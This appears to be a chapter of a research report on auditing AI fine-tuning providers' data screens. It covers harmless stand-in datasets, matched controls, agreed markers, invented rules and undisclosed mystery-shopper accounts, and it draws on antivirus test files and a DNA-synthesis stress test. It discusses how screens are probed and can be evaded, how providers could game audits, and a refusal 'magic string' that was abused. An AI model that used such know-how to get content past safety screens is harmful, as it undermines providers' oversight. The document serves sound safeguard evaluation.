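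A company may also have a good reason to withhold details about a screen, since they could help people evade it. The auditor could invite every provider to correct its entries before testing and to add confidential ones. For each confidential entry, the auditor would publish only whether testing supported the claim. Providers would learn from the invitation that an audit was coming, so the auditor should send it months ahead and give no test dates.

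## Building harmless stand-in datasets

To find out which providers screen for weapons instructions, an auditor has to use stand-in datasets that do no harm even if a model learns from them. Real weapons instructions would be dangerous to store and share, and any provider that failed to catch them would train a harmful model.

Providers build their safeguards to stop harmful files, and a stand-in isn't harmful. If a provider accepts one, the auditor can't tell from that result alone whether the provider's data screen is weak or correctly classified the file as harmless.

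People who test antivirus software have argued about harmless stand-ins since the 1990s. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a guide from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), discusses a virus simulator that Doren Rosenthal sold for many years. The simulator was based on the premise that a scanner able to detect a real virus should also detect an imitation. AMTSO calls this premise false, because there is no reason for a scanner to detect random fragments of a virus. Some testers used the simulator to compare products anyway, and vendors added detection for its files to avoid losing marks, which did nothing to protect their customers.

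The objection is weaker for fine-tuning. A virus scanner looks for programs that do damage, but an AI company's policy usually also forbids a lot of text that is improper but not dangerous. A file full of schoolyard insults could break a rule against harassment, and the provider would be right to block it under that rule. So the auditor can look for files that a provider should block by its own standards. How well the results predict the provider's handling of worse files is a separate question.

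### What a stand-in has to predict

Test designers call this a problem of construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a score gives evidence about what the test is meant to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

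A stand-in dataset is valid for a particular check if the check's result on it predicts the result on the harmful data it replaces. The same dataset can be valid for one check and useless for another. For example, forbidden text that barely changes the model may be a good test of a data screen but not of a post-training check, which would have little change to detect.

The stand-ins also have to be about equally valid for every provider. Suppose Providers A and B would each stop 90% of harmful files, but A stops 80% of the stand-ins and B stops 20%, because B ignores mild material. The audit would rank A far above B even though they protect the public equally well. Sending more stand-ins of the same kind wouldn't help, because the bias would remain.

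Bean and colleagues describe several ways to assess validity, some of which are useful here. Content validity means that the test covers all the important parts of its subject. A dataset of only insults has poor content validity if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about malware. Discriminant validity means that the score isn't affected by unrelated things, such as a file's length or topic. Predictive validity is the hardest to establish, because it requires a calibration study that compares verdicts on stand-ins with verdicts on hazardous data.

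An auditor can partly test stand-in datasets without any hazardous data. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that several measurements of the same ability should agree to some extent. The auditor could have two teams write stand-ins for the same rule without seeing each other's work. If the providers rank very differently on the two sets, at least one set is a poor measure of how well providers enforce the rule. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams may have made the same mistake, such as writing files that were too mild.

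Until somebody completes a calibration study, the auditor should report a 70% detection rate as "stopped 70% of our stand-ins", not "stops 70% of dangerous files".

### An agreed marker

The simplest stand-in is a harmless file that every provider has agreed to block. Antivirus companies have had one since the early 1990s. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), offers a 68-character program that only prints a message identifying itself as a test file. Most antivirus products react to it as if it were a virus. EICAR compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. Before the industry agreed on this file, most vendors had their own test files, which other vendors' products ignored.

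AMTSO approves of using the file to check that a scanner is running. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* is a web page that tries to download the file onto a visitor's computer. If the download succeeds, the visitor's protection is badly configured or falls short of industry practice. But it opposes using the file to compare products, because a scanner that detects it may not detect any real viruses.

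A marker for fine-tuning could be a file of fifty lines, each containing the same agreed nonsense sentence. If a provider blocked the file, the auditor would know that a screen was running for that base model, training method and region. This would settle some questions that documents leave open, such as whether Microsoft's data screen covers the open-weight models on its list. But a provider could pass by adding one line of code that looks for the sentence, so the auditor should report the marker as a yes-or-no result and leave it out of the detection rate.

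The industry would have to define the marker exactly. Harley, Myers and Willems (2010), in *Test Files and Product Evaluation*, explain that the original EICAR definition covered any file that started with the 68 characters. A worm then appeared that started with the same characters, and many products mistook it for the test file. In 2003 EICAR tightened the definition so that only blank characters could follow the 68, up to a total length of 128.

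AI companies have some experience with markers. In September 2025, Anthropic's page *Handle streaming refusals* gave developers a fixed piece of text that made Claude refuse, so they could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that outsiders could use this text to halt other people's applications. Anthropic had disabled it by May 2026 and removed it from the page by November.

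A public marker for fine-tuning would carry a similar risk. Someone could put it in product reviews or emails that a company later collected for training, which would make the fine-tuning job fail. To avoid this, the marker should count only when it makes up the whole file, as in EICAR's tightened definition. A stray copy in a customer's data would then have no effect.

### Mild breaches of published policy

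To estimate how much a data screen catches, the auditor needs files closer to what the screen is supposed to stop. One option is text that clearly breaks the provider's published rules but would do little damage if a model learned from it. For example, the replies in the training files might insult the customer or, if the provider forbids helping people cheat, contain homework for students to hand in as their own.

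The provider doesn't have to agree to anything beforehand, and it can't easily claim that it had no reason to block the file. To compare companies, the auditor can line up their policies and use only the rules they share. Policy wording can change, so the auditor needs to record the exact sentence each file breaks and its date. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), for instance, describes revisions that took effect on 20 November, including clearer protections for children and teenagers.

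The main weakness is that a company may forbid something without screening training files for it. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,000 rules from over 150 official policy documents, used language models to write examples that broke them to varying degrees, and ran 19 moderation tools on the examples. The table shows the share of rule-breaking examples that four of the tools caught in four fields.

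| Moderation tool | Finance | Law | Education | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| OmniMod (OpenAI) | 9.1% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 46.9% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 53.0% | 33.1% | 43.9% | 79.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86.0% | 74.3% | 84.4% | 90.0% |

These are general moderation tools, and the companies may check training files with other tools. The figures may also reflect what each tool looks for more than how well it works. A forged legal document fits none of the four categories that Microsoft's fine-tuning screen covers. If Azure Content Safety has a similar scope, its near-zero score for law is not a malfunction. Similarly, an auditor who sent Microsoft a file about cheating on homework would learn nothing about how Microsoft handles violent content.

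The file must therefore break a rule that the provider's screen is supposed to cover. Hate and violence are the most promising subjects for a shared test, because Microsoft and OpenAI both list them when describing their fine-tuning checks.

Severity is harder to deal with. A mild file may fall below the provider's threshold, but the auditor can only make the files so severe before they stop being harmless.

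### Invented rules and fictional subjects

An invented rule removes this limit on severity. The provider agrees in advance to forbid something that doesn't exist, such as instructions for operating a fictional machine, and the auditor later uploads files containing those instructions without announcing when. Since nobody can operate the machine, the files can be as explicit and detailed as real hazardous data.

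How easily a provider could take part depends on its screen. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that label content according to a written policy the user supplies. A provider that used one of them could add the invented rule as a paragraph of text. A provider whose screen recognises a fixed set of categories might have to train it on new examples first. The test would then partly measure how easily each provider can change its screen, and a provider with an excellent but inflexible screen would do badly.

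Even flexible models struggle to apply unfamiliar rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which rules of a policy were broken in each of 1,000 conversations. Each conversation was paired with three policies: one with plain rules, one with added exceptions and conditions, and one that restated the second policy in entirely fictional concepts. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases with the plain policies, 35.3% with the added exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with the fictional concepts.

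The fall from 35.3% to 12.9% is the best guide to how much the fiction itself lowered performance, because those two policies have the same structure. An audit should be much easier, because the policies averaged about twenty rules each and one mistake made the whole answer wrong, whereas a data screen only has to decide whether to stop the file. Still, an auditor should keep an invented rule short, name the fictional subject in it and avoid exceptions. Otherwise a provider could fail because it misunderstood the rule.

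A second weakness is that only an auditor would upload such a file. The provider could make its screen stricter about the fictional machine, and no real customer would complain. Once the screen stopped one file, the provider would also know which account belonged to the auditor. Files about invented subjects should therefore come from different accounts than the rest of the test.

### Matched controls

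A matched control is an ordinary file that resembles a stand-in dataset in length, format and topic but breaks no rule. Auditors use matched controls to measure the false rejection rate and to check whether the screen is reacting to the forbidden content or just to the topic.

Kang and colleagues gave each of their rule-breaking examples a safe twin on the same topic, and their results show why this matters. They report two figures for each tool: the detection rate D, and a combined score called F1, which falls when a tool misses breaches or flags safe text. With equal numbers of breaches and safe twins, the two figures also reveal the false rejection rate R:

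F1 = 2D / (1 + D + R), so R = 2D / F1 − 1 − D

In the field of law, Meta's LlamaGuard 2 caught 86.6% of the breaches, more than any other tool, so an audit without controls would have ranked it first. But its F1 was 0.622, which gives a false rejection rate of R = 2 × 0.866 / 0.622 − 1 − 0.866, or about 0.92. It flagged nearly everything about law, including the safe twins. Granite Guardian 3B caught fewer breaches, 74.3%, but the same calculation gives it a false rejection rate of about 11%. These rates are approximate if the published scores are averages over several kinds of breach, but the difference between the two tools is too large for that to matter much.

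Controls can also include harmless text that contains alarming words. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests for language models, includes questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. A model that refuses to answer is probably reacting to the word "kill". A few lines like this in a control file would expose a screen that flags words regardless of their meaning.

It is difficult to decide how closely the controls should match the stand-ins. If a control is too close to the forbidden content, a sensible provider might block it, and the auditor would wrongly record a false rejection. If it is too bland, every provider will accept it and the auditor will learn nothing. The auditor should therefore include some controls that are close to the stand-ins and others that resemble the files most customers upload, and report the false rejection rate for each group separately. The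 rate for the close controls shows how finely a screen can distinguish harmless content from forbidden content, while the rate for the everyday files better indicates how often an ordinary business would have harmless files rejected.

### What the auditor needs from the provider

Markers and invented rules work only if the provider has agreed to them in advance, because otherwise it does nothing wrong by accepting fifty lines of nonsense.

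| Design | Needs agreement in advance? | If the provider stops the file | If the provider accepts the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed marker | Yes | A screen is running | The screen is off, or the provider never added the marker |
| Mild breach | No | The screen enforces that rule, if the provider accepts the matched control | The screen is weak, or the file is below its threshold |
| Invented rule | Yes | The provider can enforce a new rule | The provider couldn't enforce this rule, but may do better with real ones |
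| Matched control | No | A false rejection | The correct result |

Some providers will decline to take part, and the auditor should mark them as untested on these two designs, not as failed. The providers that agree will probably be the more confident ones, so their average result may be better than the industry's. Mild breaches and matched controls are the only designs that can cover every provider, so they should supply the main figures.

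Agreement alone doesn't make a stand-in valid. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a further condition. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is below some level. In the paper's example, an imaginary developer pays people to try to get answers to a list of harmful requests. Giving them the real list might spread dangerous information, so the developer may use a less risky proxy. But it has to justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trains its safeguards to refuse the proxy requests as thoroughly as the real ones.

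In an audit, the provider could supply this evidence for an invented rule. It could report how many examples it used to train its screen on the invented subject and on real weapons data, which thresholds it set for each, and how often the screen caught the provider's own test files. If the provider had trained the screen on 10,000 examples of weapons data but only ten about the fictional machine, a poor result on the machine would be weak evidence of how the screen performs on weapons data. If the numbers were reversed, a good result would be just as misleading. The condition should therefore require the provider to train the screen as thoroughly on the proxy as on real weapons data, and no more thoroughly.

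Even when a provider meets the condition, equal training may not lead to equal performance, because dangerous chemistry shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary chemistry, while a made-up machine has a name that appears nowhere else. The evidence that the provider meets the condition also comes from the provider itself, and an outside auditor can't easily check it. Meeting the condition is a good reason for an audit to include a stand-in, but it doesn't replace a calibration study.

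Clymer and colleagues also require the developer to keep the test requests, and the process for producing them, away from the staff who build the safeguards. The provider can still train its safeguards on the proxy if it writes its own training examples. The auditor gives it the invented rule and perhaps a short description of the fictional subject, but none of the test files.

A provider has probably trained its screen less thoroughly on mild breaches, such as insults, than on threats of violence. Clymer and colleagues discuss another kind of argument that fits this case better. When there are too many routes to harm to test them all, a developer can choose tasks that are especially easy to get past the safeguards, perhaps because they are close to legitimate uses. If attackers can't manage those, they probably can't manage the rest of the category. Similarly, a screen that stops mild insults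 will probably stop vicious ones, but a screen that accepts mild insults may still stop vicious ones. A high detection rate on mild breaches is therefore better evidence than a low one, but only about the same category, so a high rate on insults wouldn't show whether the screen stops malware.

### Building and checking the files

The auditor should produce stand-ins and controls in families. A family is a group of files written to one specification, such as ten stand-ins and ten controls about insults in customer service. The procedure for each family has six steps:

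1. **Write the specification.** It names the check the files are meant to test, quotes the rule with its date, and lists what the files may and may not contain. It also fixes the language, format and number of lines.
2. **Draft each stand-in together with its control.** Writing them as a pair makes it easier to keep the length, tone and topic the same.
3. **Have blinded reviewers rate every file.** The reviewers don't know which files are stand-ins or which providers will receive them. They answer two questions: does the file break the quoted rule, and could it help anyone cause harm?
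4. **Train a small model on each file.** The auditor uses an open-weight model on its own computers and tests whether the result is harmless.
5. **Discard failures.** If either file in a pair fails, the auditor drops both.
6. **Set aside some families unused.** These are for later rounds of the audit.

Language models can help with the drafting. Zhang and colleagues used several models to write their conversations and policies, had the models check one another's work, and then had human experts review the results in two rounds. Human review is important because models may produce many very similar files. Bean and colleagues warn that adding synthetic examples can make a test less representative, and they recommend sampling items at random or from each part of the subject. They found that 27.0% of benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever data was easiest to get.

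Reviewers will sometimes disagree, even when they are experts working from a detailed guide. When two of Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers assessed the same papers using such a guide, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging whether a file breaks one quoted rule should be easier, but the auditor should still discard any stand-in that divides the reviewers, because a provider can reasonably accept a file if informed people can't agree that it breaks the rule. Before seeing the ratings, the auditor should decide how much disagreement to allow.

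The training test should judge whether a stand-in is harmless by comparing it with its control, because Qi and colleagues found that even ordinary files can weaken a model's refusals. Requiring no change at all would eliminate nearly every file, including the controls. The auditor trains one copy of the small model on each file, asks both copies the same set of harmful questions, and discards the pair if the stand-in's copy answers noticeably more of them. As with the providers' jobs, the auditor should train on each file more than once. A provider's larger model may still react differently from the small one, so the auditor should never put a fine-tuned model to real use and should delete each one after the test.

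A file that passes this test will probably also pass a provider's post-training check, and it should, because the model is harmless. Post-training checks are therefore much harder than data screens to audit with stand-ins. An auditor could use a mild breach that visibly changes the model's behavior in a category the check covers, such as making it insult people. The auditor could also use an invented rule, if the provider agrees to add questions about the fictional subject to its own test.

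### A worked example

Suppose a provider agrees to enforce this invented rule: "Training files must not teach a model how to wind a Pellan clock. They may describe Pellan clocks or mention that people wind them." Pellan clocks don't exist, but like many real rules, this one bans instructions and allows discussion.

The specification requires a stand-in dataset of 100 English lines, written for a clock shop's customer service assistant. In a typical line, the customer asks how to wind a Pellan clock inherited from an aunt. The assistant tells the customer to open the back, turn the brass key four times to the left, and wait for a click before closing it.

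The control also has 100 lines. In the matching line, the customer asks how to dust the clock from the same aunt, and the assistant replies that you open the back, wipe the brass key with a dry cloth, and wait a minute before closing it. The two replies have almost the same length and structure. About twenty of the control's lines mention winding without explaining it. For example, one customer asks who winds the Pellan clock in the town museum and learns that the caretaker does it on Sundays.

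The reviewers receive both files without labels and should agree that the stand-in breaks the rule and the control doesn't. If a control line told the customer to turn the key to check it for rust, a reviewer could fairly object that this explains how to wind the clock, and the auditor would discard the pair. In the training test, the model copy trained on the stand-in should give confident instructions for a clock that nobody owns and refuse harmful requests about as often as the copy trained on the control.

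The auditor then uploads the two files as separate jobs. Each combination of results has a different likely explanation:

| Stand-in | Control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Accepted | The screen enforces the rule |
| Stopped | Stopped | The screen reacts to any mention of Pellan clocks |
| Accepted | Accepted | The provider hasn't added the rule, or its screen can't apply it |
| Accepted | Stopped | A technical error or an unrelated rule, which the auditor should look into |

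One pair provides little evidence, and the auditor needs more pairs to detect smaller differences between providers. The example is also easier than most real rules, because the name "Pellan" appears in every forbidden file. A failure would therefore be hard to explain, but a provider that passed would still have to show that it could recognise dangerous instructions on subjects that real customers also write about.

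### Keeping the files useful for later rounds

A test file loses value once providers have seen it. AMTSO describes how this happened to Spycar, a set of harmless programs that imitated spyware to test whether security products could recognise suspicious behaviour. Vendors could write detections for those specific programs, so a product could pass without being able to recognise the behaviour. AMTSO concluded that Spycar had long been of little use for evaluating products.

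Files in a fine-tuning audit can leak even if they are never published, because the auditor gives each one to the provider when uploading it. A provider that later identified the auditor's account could add every file from that account to the training data for its screen. This could happen without any intent to cheat if the provider routinely trains its screen on files it has stopped. Published files can also end up in the training data of the language models that some screens use. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing existing material makes this more likely, and recommend writing new items. The datasets from Kang and Zhang are both public, so an auditor could learn from their design but shouldn't upload their examples.

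The auditor should therefore set aside whole families rather than individual files. The ten stand-ins in a family resemble one another, so a screen trained on nine would probably detect the tenth. With twelve families, an auditor could use four in each of three yearly rounds. For invented rules, each new round also needs a new fictional subject that the provider agrees to.

Repeating one old family of files in each round would help auditors detect leakage. Suppose a provider stopped 50% of the files in both the repeated and new families in the first two rounds, but in the third it stopped 95% of the repeated family and still 50% of the new ones. It would almost certainly have learned to recognise the repeated files, and the auditor should rank it on the new ones. If both rates had risen to 95%, the provider's screen would probably have improved.

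Readers still need enough information to judge the test. For each family, the auditor can publish:

- the rule it quotes, with the date;
- the number of files, their length and their language;
- how often the reviewers agreed, and how many pairs the auditor discarded;
- the results of the training test;
- one example pair written for publication and never uploaded to any provider.

The auditor should withhold the files, the detailed specifications and any prompts it used to write them. A provider that had the prompts could produce thousands of similar files and train its screen on them. A second auditor could inspect the withheld material under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that it matches the published description.

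The auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of every file before the first upload. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the hash. Once a family is no longer in use, the auditor can release its files, and anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that the files have not changed since the auditor published the original hashes.

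## Running mystery-shopper accounts

Keeping the files secret is not enough if the provider knows which account belongs to the auditor. Its staff could review the auditor's uploads by hand or apply stricter settings, and the audit would then measure a service that ordinary customers never get. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

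Special treatment can also be innocent, since an engineer who sees a well-known auditor's name on a job may take more care with it. A mystery-shopper account prevents both kinds, as long as the provider's operating staff don't find out that it belongs to an audit.

### Five ways to audit an online service

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces this kind of test to the 1970s, when researchers at the US housing department used it to detect racial discrimination. In a common version, researchers send employers equivalent job applications under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compare the replies. The employers aren't told about the study, because they might behave better than usual if they knew.

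Sandvig and colleagues adapted the method to internet platforms and described five designs:

| Design | How it works | Use in a fine-tuning audit |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Researchers read the platform's code | Needs the provider's consent, and the code may not reveal what happens to a particular file |
| Noninvasive user audit | Researchers ask users what happened to them | Could collect complaints about rejected files, but without matched controls |
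| Scraping audit | A script sends the platform repeated requests | Could automate uploads, but wouldn't behave like a customer |
| Sock puppet audit | Programs pose as users, often through false accounts | Gives full control over the customer's profile, but needs invented people |
| Crowdsourced audit | Real people use the platform and pass on the results | Real customers upload the auditor's files |

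"Auditing Algorithms" (Sandvig et al., 2014) describes the crowdsourced audit as the most promising design. According to the paper, a few hired testers probably couldn't produce enough data, because platforms tailor their output to each user and a pattern may only emerge over many tests. A fine-tuning audit can be smaller, since it may need only several hundred jobs, which a few dozen people could run.

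Housing audits measured discrimination across many landlords, so no single landlord mattered much to the result. Sandvig and colleagues point out that an audit of a platform usually targets one company, which is likely to fight back. A fine-tuning auditor who names providers should expect the same response and keep records that can withstand a challenge.

### The 1918 influenza orders

The closest precedent is a test of companies that make DNA to order. Some of these companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily check orders and customers. In October 2023, researchers at MIT ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, from 38 companies. Thirty-six of them shipped the fragments (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, 2026).

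Esvelt (2024) says in *Testimony of Professor Kevin M. Esvelt* that the FBI had approved the test. The orders were legal because US law restricts the intact DNA but not fragments of it. The researchers prepared them so that a company following US government guidance should have detected them. The guidance also told companies to then ask the customer's biosafety officer whether the research was legitimate.

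The customer looked like a poor candidate for such an order. The researchers used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave an office as the shipping address. The customer falsely claimed to work at a desk-based nonprofit with no laboratory and used its contact details.

Only one of the 36 companies asked for evidence that the work was authorised. It had noticed fragments of the gene for the toxin ricin, which the researchers had also ordered and had made easier to detect. It shipped the influenza fragments without comment.

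The researchers later repeated the test with eight US firms outside the consortium. By then, they expected law enforcement to have spoken to every company, and they did not disguise the new orders. All eight firms shipped the orders, and none verified the customer's identity, asked for authorisation or reported the order.

Consortium members shipped the orders about as often as other companies did. *Spanish Flu Killed 50 Million* (Miller, 2025) puts the number of members that shipped at 12 of 13, which leaves 24 of the 25 other companies. These figures don't show whether members screen better, because the researchers prepared the orders differently for the two groups. An auditor who sent different files to different fine-tuning providers would have the same problem. Miller also wrongly writes that the researchers recreated the virus. They tested the assembly steps only on harmless equivalents.

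The researchers' conclusion changed between versions. In 2024, *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted them as finding that nearly all screening practices in use in October 2023 failed to reject the orders. The 2026 paper puts more of the blame on the law, concluding that voluntary screening cannot keep a pandemic virus out of reach and that governments should regulate fragments and require regular tests like this one.

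The later conclusion fits the evidence better. Several consortium members told the researchers that they had detected the sequences and shipped them anyway, because the fragments were legal and harmless on their own. Some added that demanding authorisation would lose them customers to less careful firms. Edison and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell from their test whether most companies had missed the sequences or had noticed them and decided not to ask questions. A fine-tuning auditor faces the same uncertainty whenever a provider accepts a file.

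The consortium's own rules seem stricter than the law. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, its 2017 protocol committed members to supply DNA sequences from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories and research institutions doing legitimate research. A nonprofit that does only desk work hardly fits that description, although members may have thought the rule didn't cover short fragments. Under the consortium's first protocol, from 2009, members asked customers for their institution's name and a shipping address, so they may well have had the details that should have raised doubts. An auditor of fine-tuning services should save every form, message and profile page, so that anyone checking a disputed result can see what the provider knew.

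The researchers work at the MIT Media Lab, which had launched a free system for screening DNA orders privately, and their paper promotes it. Their interest in that system doesn't change how many companies shipped, but it gives critics an easy reason to distrust the study. An auditor of fine-tuning services shouldn't develop or sell a data screen that the audited providers might buy.

Finally, the test used only one kind of customer, so nobody can tell from the test whether the companies ignored the warning signs in the profile or never looked at it. To find out, the researchers would have had to send the same orders from a well-qualified customer too.

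### A stress test with several kinds of customers

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US partnership of industry, universities and government, planned a test that would vary the customers. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes the test, which the consortium scheduled for 2024 and 2025 with funding from Sentinel Bio.

EBRC would first agree on a framework with DNA companies, law enforcement, security agencies and scientists. A separate team would then invent customers with different attributes, choose sequences with different levels of risk, and order them through the companies' normal channels. EBRC would collect the results and brief the people involved using an anonymised report. It hoped to see how widely companies screen, where their practices differ, which companies need help, and which worrying sequences nobody flags.

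No results from the EBRC tests appear to have been published. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, wrote in June 2025 that early results would be available soon, but EBRC's project page still described the tests in the future tense in August 2026.

The plan improves on the MIT test because a company that helped to write the framework will find it harder to dismiss the result as unfair, and because using several customer profiles can show whether the results depend on who the customer is. The anonymised report is less suitable for fine-tuning audits, because a business choosing a provider needs to know which provider did what. Another drawback is that every company learns roughly what to expect when it agrees on the framework.

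### How much the provider should know

Mackelprang compares three ways to assess DNA companies. In a proficiency test, an assessor hands the company a set of sequences and grades its answers. In an audit of records, an outsider examines the company's systems and past decisions. In a stress test, an outsider places orders like any other customer.

The proficiency test shows what a company's screening can do but not what happens to real orders. Only the audit of records covers everything, including security and record keeping, but it depends on how faithfully the company keeps its records. The stress test shows what happens in practice, but it is the hardest to organise because it needs believable names, businesses, addresses and payment methods.

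An auditor of fine-tuning services has a similar choice:

| Approach | What the provider knows | What it measures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced | Nothing | Treatment of ordinary customers | The provider can't correct the claim register or agree to a marker or an invented rule |
| Partly announced | That an audit will happen within a year, but not the dates, accounts or files | Nearly the same | The provider may tighten its checks for the year |
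| Cooperative | Which files are tests | What the safeguards can do and, if the provider shares its records, why they stopped a file | Ordinary customers may get something different |

The main results should come from a partly announced audit, because providers can then check the claims the auditor attributes to them, and the people who open accounts have someone to contact if a provider bans them. A provider that tightened its checks for a year would probably also reject more ordinary files, which would raise its false rejection rate and drive away customers. If it could stay strict for a year without rejecting more ordinary files, it would have little reason to relax its checks afterwards.

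Adding a cooperative test helps the auditor interpret mystery-shopper results. Suppose a provider stops 90% of the stand-ins in a cooperative test but only 40% of similar files from mystery-shopper accounts. Its screen can evidently detect most of the files, so the auditor should ask whether the screen runs on every base model, whether it uses the same thresholds for everyone, and whether staff reviewed the cooperative test files by hand. If the provider stopped 40% in both tests, a weak screen would be the more likely explanation.

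The auditor has to choose the files even in a cooperative test. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) found that a company that controls the audit sample can build one that looks representative and passes a fairness test, even when its full data would fail. The paper recommends that auditors ask for the full data or further samples, and use large samples, which leave less room for undetectable manipulation. A fine-tuning provider shouldn't pick the base model or region for the test either, since it might choose whichever has the best checks.

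### Who is told in advance

At each provider, the auditor should tell one senior person who doesn't run the safeguards, such as the head of legal affairs, that an audit will take place within the next twelve months. That person should agree not to tell the staff who run the safeguards, and to restore any account the provider bans because of the test. The auditor can't enforce the promise of secrecy, but putting it in writing makes it embarrassing to break.

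A trusted outsider, such as a law firm, holds the full list of accounts and files. If a provider is about to report a customer to the police, the senior contact can ask the outsider whether the account belongs to the audit. The outsider answers only in such emergencies, because a provider could otherwise submit names until it found every account. Once the outsider confirms an account, the auditor stops using it and excludes any later results from the customer behind it.

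The auditor may need to inform the authorities too. Mackelprang warns that a stress test of DNA companies can end in a report to the FBI. She says testers need assurances beforehand, to protect themselves and to avoid wasting agents' time. A training file of mild insults is unlikely to concern the police, but one about violence could look like a threat to someone who read a few lines out of context.

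An ethics board should approve the plan before anyone opens an account. Sandvig and colleagues explain that such audits deceive people and waste their time, which researchers can justify only if the findings matter enough. They describe a business professor at Columbia University who sent restaurants a made-up letter claiming their food had poisoned him. The dean called the study an "egregious error in judgment", and two dozen restaurant owners sued. A test of safeguards against serious misuse is much easier to justify, but the auditor should still send no more files than the comparison needs, since a provider's staff may have to review each one.

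Some providers' terms forbid benchmarking or hidden identities. In those cases, the auditor needs to either get written permission from the senior contact or audit a different provider.

### Truthful accounts

The MIT researchers invented a customer, and EBRC planned to invent several. A fine-tuning auditor shouldn't do this, because some providers ask for a government ID or company registration documents, and forging them could be a crime. Fake customers would also make the comparison unreliable, since a provider might reject one because it detected the false identity rather than a problem with the training file.

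The auditor can recruit small businesses instead, as in a crowdsourced audit. Each business opens accounts in its own name, with its real address, website and bank card. If a form includes a question about the account's purpose, the business can truthfully answer that it is trying out fine-tuning services. It doesn't volunteer that an auditor supplied the files. If a provider employee asks directly whether the account is part of an audit, the business says yes, and the auditor records when this happened and stops using the account.

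Participating businesses could lose other services if a provider bans them. A company that runs its email on Microsoft's or Google's cloud, for example, could lose its email along with its fine-tuning account. The auditor should choose businesses that don't rely on the audited providers for anything important, explain the risk to them, pay them for their time, and give each one a signed letter describing the audit.

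The auditor could also register its own company and describe it accurately as a software testing business. This is simpler and puts nobody else at risk, but a provider might treat such a company differently from a shop or an accountant. The auditor would also have only one account per provider unless it registered several companies.

### Profiles that differ in one respect

An account's profile is everything the provider can see about the customer, such as its age, size, country and past use. To measure whether one of these matters, the auditor has to change it while keeping everything else the same, as in the job applications from Emily and Lakisha. Four profiles would answer the most important questions:

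| Profile | Account holder | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| New business | A small registered company with no history at the provider | How do the providers compare? |
| New individual | A private person with no history | Do providers screen individuals more strictly? |
| Established customer | A similar business that has fine-tuned models there for months | Does a good record bring lenient treatment? |
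| Declared auditor | The auditing organisation, under its own name | Does the provider treat auditors differently? |

The main comparison should use only new business accounts. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers, so it can be included only in the comparison of established customers. An auditor with little money could leave out individual accounts but should keep the declared accounts, because they are the most direct test of special treatment.

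Suppose a provider stops 24 of 40 stand-ins (60%) from new businesses and 38 of 40 similar files (95%) from declared accounts. The provider appears to be more careful when it knows that an auditor is watching. The auditor should also compare the rejection rates for the matched controls. If the provider also rejected more controls from the declared accounts, it has probably made its screen stricter for the auditor. If not, staff may be checking the auditor's files by hand, which would catch more stand-ins without stopping ordinary files.

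This comparison works only if the two groups send different files from the same families, because a provider could recognise an exact copy. The declared accounts should also submit their files last, because a provider that had already studied them might spot similar ones from the businesses. Each declared account should send as few files as a business does. If one account sent all 40, the provider might become stricter simply because the same customer kept breaking the rules.

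### Keeping the accounts alike

The best way to keep customers alike across providers is to use the same ones everywhere. For example, 20 businesses could each open an account with eight providers. Each business would have its own four files, two stand-ins and their two matched controls, and would send all four to every provider. If one provider stops a file and another accepts it, the difference can't be due to the customer or the file.

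This design needs 160 accounts and 640 jobs, and gives 40 stand-ins and 40 controls per provider. Murphy and colleagues paid an average of about $50 per job. At that rate, training would cost at most $32,000, before any repeats. The businesses' time and the work of managing them would probably cost more than the training.

The files also have to suit the business. A bakery that uploads customer service conversations about clocks might attract attention for reasons unrelated to safety. The auditor can write each pair for a particular trade, as long as the family's specification stays the same.

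A provider may watch an account more closely after stopping one file, so the order of the files matters. The auditor could randomly assign half of the businesses to upload a control first and the other half to upload a stand-in first, then compare first uploads with later ones. If a provider stops far more controls after it has stopped a stand-in, it is reacting to the customer's record as well as the file. This is a reasonable policy, but the additional stopped controls would make the provider's data screen look less accurate than it is.

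Some providers offer new customers free credit, and they may check jobs that run on it differently from paid jobs. Every business should add the same kind of bank card and buy the same small amount of credit before its first upload. If a provider refuses the card, the auditor should record a payment problem, because a refused card isn't evidence about the provider's safeguards.

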